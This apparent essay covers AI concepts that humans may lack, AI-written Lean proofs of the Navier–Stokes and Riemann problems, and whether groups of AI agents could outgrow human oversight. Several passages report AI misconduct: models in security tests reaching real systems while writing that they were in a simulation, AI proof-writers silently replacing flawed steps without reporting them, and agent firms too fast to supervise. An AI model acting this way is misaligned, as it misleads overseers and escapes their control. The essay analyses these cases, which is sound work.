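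Nobody told the grandmasters what the ideas were, and the researchers had trouble putting them into words. They say one idea seems to use the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but that it isn't clear exactly what their two sample positions have in common. One grandmaster still went from solving none of four puzzles based on this idea to solving two of four.

Two puzzles aren't much evidence, but people do learn things they can't describe. They can recognise a friend's walk from across a street, for example, but would struggle to say what is distinctive about it. So people may be able to learn an idea even if nobody has named it.

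### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that people and models have different concepts, and they propose inventing words for the ones that people lack. They accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough. But without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't easily make the word "houseboat". This argument is about ideas whose descriptions are too long to use conveniently, so at most it concerns the third sense.

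Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and adjusts only that word's list of numbers, until using the word in a request produces the intended kind of answer. In one trial, they had a Gemma model score its own answers out of five, then trained a word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma's scores rewarded. Answers averaged 3.8 when they used the word to request extremely good ones, and 3.2 when they requested extremely "not good" ones. The difference is small, but the answers contained some clues about what the word meant. Gemma gave an effusive recipe for tiramisu in response to the first request and refused to supply one in response to the second.

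Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether ordinary English could replace such words. They trained words for seven kinds of answer and asked Gemma what each one meant. Another Google model, Gemini, turned Gemma's replies into an instruction, which the researchers used in place of the word. They also tried single English words that Gemma had offered as synonyms. The table gives some of the results, on a scale where 0 is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 means its answers matched the training examples on average.

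| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| One sentence long | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Uses "like" very often | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 39 |

A long description usually worked almost as well as the new word, although it worked badly for the frequent use of "like". Single synonyms did much worse, and some made no sense to people. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Both models associated "lack" with brevity, a familiar concept that English speakers don't connect with that word.

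The researchers had chosen all seven kinds of answer themselves, so the success of the descriptions is weak evidence about distinctions that nobody chose. In an experiment that came closer to testing those, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. A person reading two answers would often be unable to say to which one Gemini would assign the higher probability. Yet Gemma gave suitable answers 67 per cent of the time when requests included the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers gave it five examples instead. People can therefore use a name for a distinction that they can't draw themselves.

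### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate what a model can readily put into words from everything else inside it. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the model's internal state that made that token more likely, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand texts so that the direction didn't depend on any one context. They call the set of states built from a few of these directions the J-space.

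In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. Its J-space contained "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word was in the request or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lay outside the J-space.

Models also keep track of things like a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line. People have names for these features even if a model doesn't readily report them, so it would be a mistake to treat them as xeno-representations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way the human brain adjusts our posture as we read without our noticing. Physiologists can describe how the brain does this, even though the reader can't.

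Because the method starts from a vocabulary, it finds directions linked to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express, and it would certainly miss a concept with no name. But removing the nameable part badly damaged complex reasoning, which is slight evidence against the idea that such reasoning happens mainly in nameless terms.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be easy to read but misleading. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of security tests in which its models had reached real computer systems by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the attacks didn't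 reliably stop. Anthropic concluded that people should be careful about inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say this isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

Written messages can also become hard to read. Pierucci and colleagues mention experiments in which Lee, Cho and Kiela took programs that had learned to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for completing a task. The programs' messages drifted away from ordinary language but still helped them complete the task. The content may still have been familiar, just as a doctor's abbreviations can be unreadable to a patient but mean only "twice a day after meals".

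### Whether models are converging

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that AI models tend towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. If the same were true of all capable minds, there would be little room for distinctions that only machines use.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić later adjusted the measures of similarity to account for model size. Pierucci and colleagues report that this made the evidence for overall convergence much weaker, but that the same things were still close neighbours in different models. Similarly, two maps of a town could both show the bakery beside the church and the station beside the river, but place the church at opposite ends of the town.

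Agreement about which ideas are neighbours could help people learn an unfamiliar distinction, because a teacher could start from familiar ideas close to it. Translation would then fail only partially, which Davidson thought made sense. But agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Two models could share a distinction that we lack. They could also agree with us only because they learned from human writing, and might diverge from us once they learned from something else.

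Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more things, but better performance alone doesn't imply this. Their better example is that changing one meaningless word in a request can drastically alter a model's answer. People can't yet explain why this happens. It may be a fault in the model, but it suggests that models sometimes respond to features of a text that readers ignore.

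### Ideas that only machines have learned

The clearest evidence so far, mainly from AlphaZero and four grandmasters, is for the second sense of exceeding, which covers ideas that people can follow once told. Some work that sounds more radical also belongs under this sense. Artiles and colleagues call research directions "alien science" if they make sense but existing scientists would be unlikely to think of them. Pierucci and colleagues say people could still understand and test these ideas once someone had stated them.

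Evidence for the third sense is more indirect. A model's full calculation is certainly too long for anyone to hold in mind, but nobody has shown that a particular concept inside a model has no shorter explanation. There is no evidence yet for the fourth sense, but most of the experiments began with words or ideas that people already had, so they weren't well suited to finding any.

A better place to look is among ideas that one program can learn from another but people can't learn from either. The chess idea about valuing space over material is a possible candidate, since the AI student learned it but a grandmaster didn't, though he had only four examples and limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them see how AlphaZero replies to their own moves. If that didn't help, the players could also work together and use notes and computers, which should help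 with an idea in the third sense but not with one in the fourth.

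## Proofs that computers can check and people cannot yet understand

In late 2026, mathematicians were using notes, computers and each other's help to understand proofs that AI systems had written. They had every line of each proof, and software had confirmed that each line followed from the ones before it, but at first nobody could explain why the results were true.

### How Lean checks a proof

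A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, we would first have to define an even number as twice some whole number. If our two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). This is twice a whole number, so the sum is even. We would have to justify each step, however obvious, by a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. If we wrote 2(m − n) instead of 2(m + n) by mistake, Lean would reject the proof.

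A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The kernel applies fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If an AI model produces a thousand flawed arguments and one sound one, only the sound one should pass.

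A proof can pass Lean's checks and still be worthless if its definitions are wrong. If we had defined an even number as any multiple of one, Lean would have accepted a proof that 7 is even, so someone has to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) summarises four questions about Lean proofs written by AI, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published in November 2026. They ask whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles (meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors), whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Someone could get satisfactory answers to all four and still not know why the theorem is true.

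### Earlier arguments about computer proofs

Mathematicians had argued about this before, over the four-colour theorem. Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to fewer than two thousand arrangements, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, which removed most of the remaining doubt. It still relied on a computer to check hundreds of cases, and nobody has found a short reason why four colours are enough.

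The American mathematician William Thurston wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that he thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether Appel and Haken were right. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his view that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other people left the subject, although plenty remained to be done. His papers told them which problems he had solved but didn't teach them to think about foliations as he did.

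In some other cases, a person understood an argument and wanted a machine to confirm it. The German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs in 2020 because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later, the check showed that he was right. In *FOM Digest, Vol 188, Issue 25*, from a 2018 mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, a contributor had already imagined the reverse, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about which people understood nothing except that it was correct. The contributor wrote that correctness by itself "is worth very little" without some sense of understanding.

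### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The first big case of this kind in 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a flow that starts out smooth to "blow up", or reach infinite speed. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000.

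OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had proved that such a flow can blow up. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which would cost perhaps $6 million to $10 million at the company's public prices. The agents produced a 166-page manuscript, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally accepted the theorem as true.

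They were much less happy with the manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans", because it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said it was terribly written. He admitted that the results he had rushed out in response were not very well written either.

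A paper can be hard to read because its ideas are hard or because they are badly explained, and readers often can't tell which at first. Gómez-Serrano's complaint suggests that the writing was at least part of the trouble here. Lean may also have made it easier to publish before the writing was ready. On 9 September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that the Navier–Stokes papers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before explaining it properly.

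The economist Filipe Campante argued that proofs like this one could make human experts more valuable. He based this on an experiment in which some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they trusted the news less, including their own paper, but they visited it more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante reasoned that people want reliable information more when it becomes scarce, so they should also want mathematicians who can tell them what a machine has done.

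The comparison is weaker for mathematics than for news, because Lean can already check whether a proof is correct. Campante replies that people would still need experts to test whether things work. But the mathematicians in September mostly wanted an explanation rather than a test, and experts will be one of the few sources of explanations only as long as machines are bad at writing them.

### One theorem with two different proofs

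The fact that the Lean code passed doesn't prove that the 166 pages are right, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one example, which needs only school algebra, they asked ChatGPT to turn into Lean a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, for instance, the expression equals 1 and the supposed factors give −1. ChatGPT returned Lean code that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. A user who looked only at the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

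The Navier–Stokes paper also differs from its Lean code. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function by using four more derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those rates, and so on) than the limit covers. The closest result in the code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof adds up a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different limits for a term that involves pressure, and reach them by different arguments. The weaker results were evidently enough, since the Lean code proves the theorem.

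Bastounis and colleagues argue that compiling the Lean code does not check the written proof, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. They explain that an AI system told to produce Lean code that compiles will keep revising the argument until it succeeds. If it finds a mistake in the text, it has good reason to replace that step but no reason to report the mistake. So mathematicians who want to learn from the readable proof still have to check it themselves, line by line.

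Bastounis and colleagues also prove a much more general result, that resolving every ambiguity across all possible mathematical texts is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare one paper with one set of Lean files, as the team did, though they found the work slow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors with a formula called the zeta function. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains his proposal that all the inputs for which this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the estimate is about as accurate as it could be, and its error grows only a little faster than the square root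 of the number we count up to. Computers had confirmed that trillions of these zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. He wrote that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the hypothesis and a more general version that covers a family of similar functions. Anthropic says that for a smaller result about the zeta function earlier in the year, Claude did write a paper, two of the company's mathematicians studied it, and another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version.

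thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar approach to the real problem. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He gave one example that he thought would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with one kind of symmetry over to functions with another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them. "And yet, what else could it be?" Alpöge added.

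In a footnote that Hindustan Times quotes, he wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

### Checking 17 million lines

The day after the announcement, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms that Lean users normally accept. He also found no errors when he ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, or when he ran the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems needed through a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently.

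These checks would mean little if the code proved the wrong statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not choose a wording that suited them, and software confirmed that they had proved the Mathlib version. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used the proof to test whether he could derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test is useful because a subtly wrong formal statement would probably fail to imply them.

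Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Understanding AI points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Accepting the certificate requires very little trust in Anthropic, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

Alpöge's note mentioned an attempt at a readable written explanation that came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Business Standard reports that a few days later he apologised and said the figure was a joke, because he finds large numbers very funny. Outsiders could count the lines of code but had no way to check the page count. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

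### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein and his collaborators checked the compact edition by the next day, and six different proof-checking kernels accepted it.

A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would get through 2,880 lines a day. At that rate, the original 17 million lines would take her about 5,900 days, or 16 years without a day off, and the compact edition would take about 26 days.

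Much of what made the proof look superhuman in its first week was clutter, since even the readable edition is less than 2 per cent as long as the original. Claude also helped to remove that clutter, so a machine that writes an unreadable proof can sometimes write a better one.

But a short proof in Lean isn't an explanation. The edition that Sernau's group meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, because names, comments and intermediate steps take up room. After her 26 days, our reader might know only that each line follows from earlier ones. She would be like someone who adds the numbers from one to a million in order and gets the right total without noticing that they form pairs with equal sums. To understand the proof, she would need to know which few of the 76,000 lines contain the main ideas, and what would go wrong without them.

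Other people were trying to find this out. Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide on 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one central inequality, which gives an upper limit for a sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in ordinary mathematical language, none of which it proved outright at that stage. The Lean code shows that the central inequality is true, so the gaps are in the guide's explanation, not in the proof.

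By 1 December he had also explained the basic argument in fifteen steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to build objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by a million and lies between 0 and 999,999 must be 0. The objects in the Riemann proof are far more complicated, but the tension between divisibility and size is the sort of thing mathematicians mean by an idea, and they can look for it elsewhere.

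Root.cz mentions two much longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which AI largely wrote and no independent person had fully reviewed. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. The extension relied on three further assumptions that still had to be compared with published theorems. Adapting an argument is usually good evidence of understanding it, but if the company's AI did the adapting, its staff may not have understood the argument any better than before.

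On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says it puts the core of the argument in an accessible form, based on the Lean proofs and Rubinstein's guide. MeteoWeb also repeats the page count that Alpöge had retracted, so its praise isn't strong evidence that the note succeeds, and specialists will have to decide whether it does. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reported at about the same time that some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof.

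### Whether to publish before understanding

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal as saying that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Maynard was delighted that the problem was solved but found the proof slightly unsatisfying. He said that hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis and that "we really wanted to know why it was true".

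Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, even though he tells his own students that the goal is understanding. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and never pretended to be its author in the usual way. He thought mathematicians could now start their real work on the hypothesis.

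Dennett used a similar library to argue that people could understand the best book on free will. The image is useful here because it separates finding a book from reading it, but it makes finding one sound too easy. Almost every book in such a library is gibberish, and many of the rest contain proofs that look correct but aren't, so picking out a correct one takes as much skill as writing it.

A readable proof can still be unreliable. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Vakil had intended to wait another year. Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and within about eight hours of its release other people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians want proofs to be both clear and correct, and in November neither Masullo's readable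 draft nor the reliable but unreadable set of files met both standards.

Terence Tao of UCLA ranked three results announced that day from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof that the simpler Euler equations can blow up. The second was a readable but incomplete proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that a fluid can blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's. The Riemann proof was last. Tao has compared what AI companies do in mathematics to strip-mining, which extracts everything of value but leaves the landscape barren. In a March interview, he said that people prize a problem like this one because they expect solving it to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas.

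Tao worries that if machines solve the famous problems first, people may no longer bother to work on the ideas, which is close to what Thurston saw happen to foliations. The aftermath of the Riemann proof is some evidence against this. Within twelve days, mathematicians had a shorter proof, a long guide and a six-page note, none of which they could have started if Alpöge had kept the code to himself. But this was the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI had released several hundred results in October, and in mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run some of the basic Lean tests on many of them, let alone explained them. Conrad's objection seems stronger for results like those, which may never attract many volunteers.

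The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A program can check a proof in a few hours, so the two years would now mainly give people time to understand the argument, though the rules don't require that they understand it.

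### A long text or a difficult idea

Mathematicians understood the task but had failed at it for 167 years, so the proof exceeds them in at least the first sense, although a mathematician chose the approach. Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts seems to belong to the second sense. The suggestion astonished Alpöge, but afterwards he could hardly imagine any other answer, much as people react when someone stands the sofa on its end.

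The third sense is harder to judge. Nobody can hold 17 million lines in mind, but most of them turned out not to matter, so the test is how long the argument is once people have explained it as well as they can. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that mathematicians working together could probably produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. About a hundred authors wrote the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, without machines. It fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and very few people have ever understood all of it. A Riemann proof that stayed that long would exceed any one reader in the third sense, but it would not be the first piece of mathematics to do so.

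A shorter explanation may not exist. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs in a given system of axioms, though a stronger system may shorten them. Nobody knows of a reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis is one of these theorems, and the rapid shortening of its proof in November suggests that it isn't.

The case does not support the fourth sense. An author can introduce a new concept in Lean only by defining it in terms of earlier ones, so a patient reader can trace every concept in the Riemann proof back to ideas that people already had. She might not understand the result, but she could represent it. For the same reason, formal proofs are a poor place to look for ideas that no human could represent. If Claude had used such an idea while searching for the proof, the idea would not appear in the code.

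## Whether groups of machines could outgrow human organisation

Mathematicians divide up the reading of a very long proof, and each has to trust what the others report. Organisations exist for much the same reason, because one person can't know or do everything a large job requires. If human limits shape human organisations, groups of machines with different limits might organise themselves in ways that people couldn't follow or control.

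### Why firms have managers

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of these limits in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He argued that nobody has enough time, knowledge or attention to compare all their options and choose the best, as economists often assumed people did. He later called this condition bounded rationality. Someone who buys gloves for a hospital can't compare every glove on the market, so she looks until she finds one that is good enough. The hospital makes her job easier by giving her a budget and a list of approved suppliers, and by leaving other decisions, such as catering, to other staff.

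Her manager's attention is limited too. Lyndall Urwick, a British writer on management, advised in the 1930s that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. Management writers call the number of people a manager directly supervises the span of control.

Talking also takes time. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 members have 45 pairs and 1,200 have 719,400. If each of 1,200 employees spent five minutes a week talking with each of the others, everyone would spend about 100 hours a week in conversation. With one manager for every eight people, the same workforce needs 173 managers on four levels, but only 1,372 reporting lines. But every report leaves something out, and more is lost at each level because managers summarise the summaries they receive.

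Simon later gave a reason for hierarchy that has little to do with human weakness. In a 1962 essay he imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished piece a watchmaker is working on falls apart. One assembles each watch in a single run, while the other makes stable units of ten parts and then joins the units. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call as each part is added, the first finishes about 43 watches per million attempts, while the second completes nine units out of ten. Machines get interrupted too, so a large group of them would probably also divide its work into stable parts. But the example doesn't explain why some parts of an organisation would be in charge of others, because the units in a watch don't supervise one another.

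### Copies, shared memory and speed

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. He says he is only 25 per cent sure that his description is roughly how such firms would work. His argument rests mainly on four differences between these systems and human staff.

Machines can copy themselves. Patel suggests that Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or duplicate a whole team that has worked well. The economist Robin Hanson had explored a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016), where the workers are computer copies of human brains. A worker could copy itself for an afternoon's work and end the copy in the evening. Nobody would have to recruit or train anyone. But 30,000 identical managers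 would all have the same blind spots, and they would stop being identical after a week on different problems.

They might also share memories. Patel's central AI would absorb whatever its copies learned, and the copies would exchange internal states instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This is harder to believe, because a machine that had stored every conversation in the company would still have to work out which ones mattered to today's decision. Simon observed in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that would apply to any mind with finite computing. Patel partly concedes this in a note, suggesting that forcing messages through a narrow channel may help turn information into insight. Still, a machine's limit could be far higher than ours, and a company might then need one level of management where people need five.

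If every member of a group reads and writes a thousand times faster, each has as much trouble keeping up with the others as before. It would help if some members ran faster than others. Hanson expected managers to run faster than the workers they supervise, and a manager who ran a hundred times faster might supervise the work of 800 people instead of eight.

Finally, copies might have no careers of their own to advance. Human firms spend a great deal on bonuses, audits and promotions to stop employees from pursuing their own interests at the firm's expense. Patel thinks this problem would disappear inside an automated company, but that would be true only if the original wanted what the owners wanted. Otherwise, every copy would have the same wrong aim. Patel himself expects worse trouble between AI managers who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing.

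The premise that machines could lack our limits is partly right. Some limits would be much looser, but attention would still be scarce, and loyalty would depend on the machines' goals. A firm like Patel's would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, and it could easily become too large and fast for anyone to follow.

### What an inspector would need

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a formal reason to think that such a group would be hard to contain. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he stated the law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a doctor may see 12 illnesses and has 3 medicines, and no medicine has the same effect on two different illnesses. Each medicine can then produce full recovery in at most one illness. At most 3 of the 12 can end in full recovery, whatever the doctor's skill, and the 12 illnesses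 must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. In general, if D is the number of disturbances and R the number of responses,

number of outcomes ≥ D / R

A regulator who wants a single acceptable outcome needs as many responses as there are kinds of trouble. If a group of machines can cause a million kinds of trouble and an agency has fifty remedies, the agency seems bound to fail.

The argument from Ashby's law is weakest where it assumes that no response works against more than one disturbance. A sprinkler puts out fires that started in many different ways, and switching off a computer stops whatever it was doing. Regulators can also reduce the variety they face, for example by making every bank fill in the same form. The law is a theorem, so it holds wherever its assumptions do, but somebody has to check them in each case.

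Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, raised a different worry in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic. He argued that modern societies rest on human reason and were unprepared for machines that reach results without being able to explain them. A judge, for example, has to give reasons so that a higher court can examine them. Kissinger wondered whether people might share the fate of the Incas, who met a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because smallpox, steel and a civil war had much to do with the Incas' defeat, and within a few generations Andean writers were petitioning the Spanish king in Spanish.

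Courts also deal with creatures that can't give reasons. When a dog bites a postman, the law can hold the owner responsible, so the judge doesn't ask why the dog bit. This works for machines as long as the court can find an owner who could have prevented the harm.

Speed is the more pressing difficulty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that people designed current institutions for people, on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. The company expects some institutions to mix humans and AI, and others to consist only of agents where these are faster or cheaper.

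### Organisations that nobody understands already

Human institutions outgrew individual understanding long ago. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

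Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a related argument in *Science* in 2025. They think large AI models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as minds. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

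This shows that people can live with organisations they don't understand, but it is less reassuring about control, because the members of a market are people, who sleep, obey courts and need paying. Things have sometimes gone differently where machines have taken over the trading. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, but they were able to act sooner, approving automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares within five weeks.

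The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that machines will outgrow human institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations and laws to slow the adoption of AI in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this leaves time to develop auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

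They are probably right about a hospital or a bank, which can refuse to hand its work to agents. The argument applies less to a company that already runs thousands of agents, because the agents may adopt a new form of organisation themselves, without people having to do so.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Engineers gave most groups of AI agents in 2025 a familiar form. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates helpers to carry out parts of it at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, developers often fix the agents' roles in advance.

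Evans and colleagues think agents will need such forms even if engineers don't impose them. They expect societies of agents to depend on roles that anyone suitable can fill, as a courtroom depends on "judge" and "jury". They accept, though, that an agent can split into copies, give each a subtask and combine the results.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving each the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams whose members worked separately also amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that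 checked the work.

Kim and colleagues explain the losses much as Simon might have done. A single agent has everything in one memory, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a lone agent when that agent could complete more than 45 per cent of a set of tasks. Better agents may therefore need less organisation, and Patel doesn't consider this way of outgrowing human institutions. The agents in the study could not merge their memories, though, so the results don't show that his firm is impossible.

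Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, a size that resembles a human span of control. But text per agent is a poor measure of the best team size, because the total kept rising as agents joined and the measure doesn't account for how good the applications were. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues tried the "surgical team" from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which specialists support one central figure. It produced results about as good as those of other designs, but took longer.

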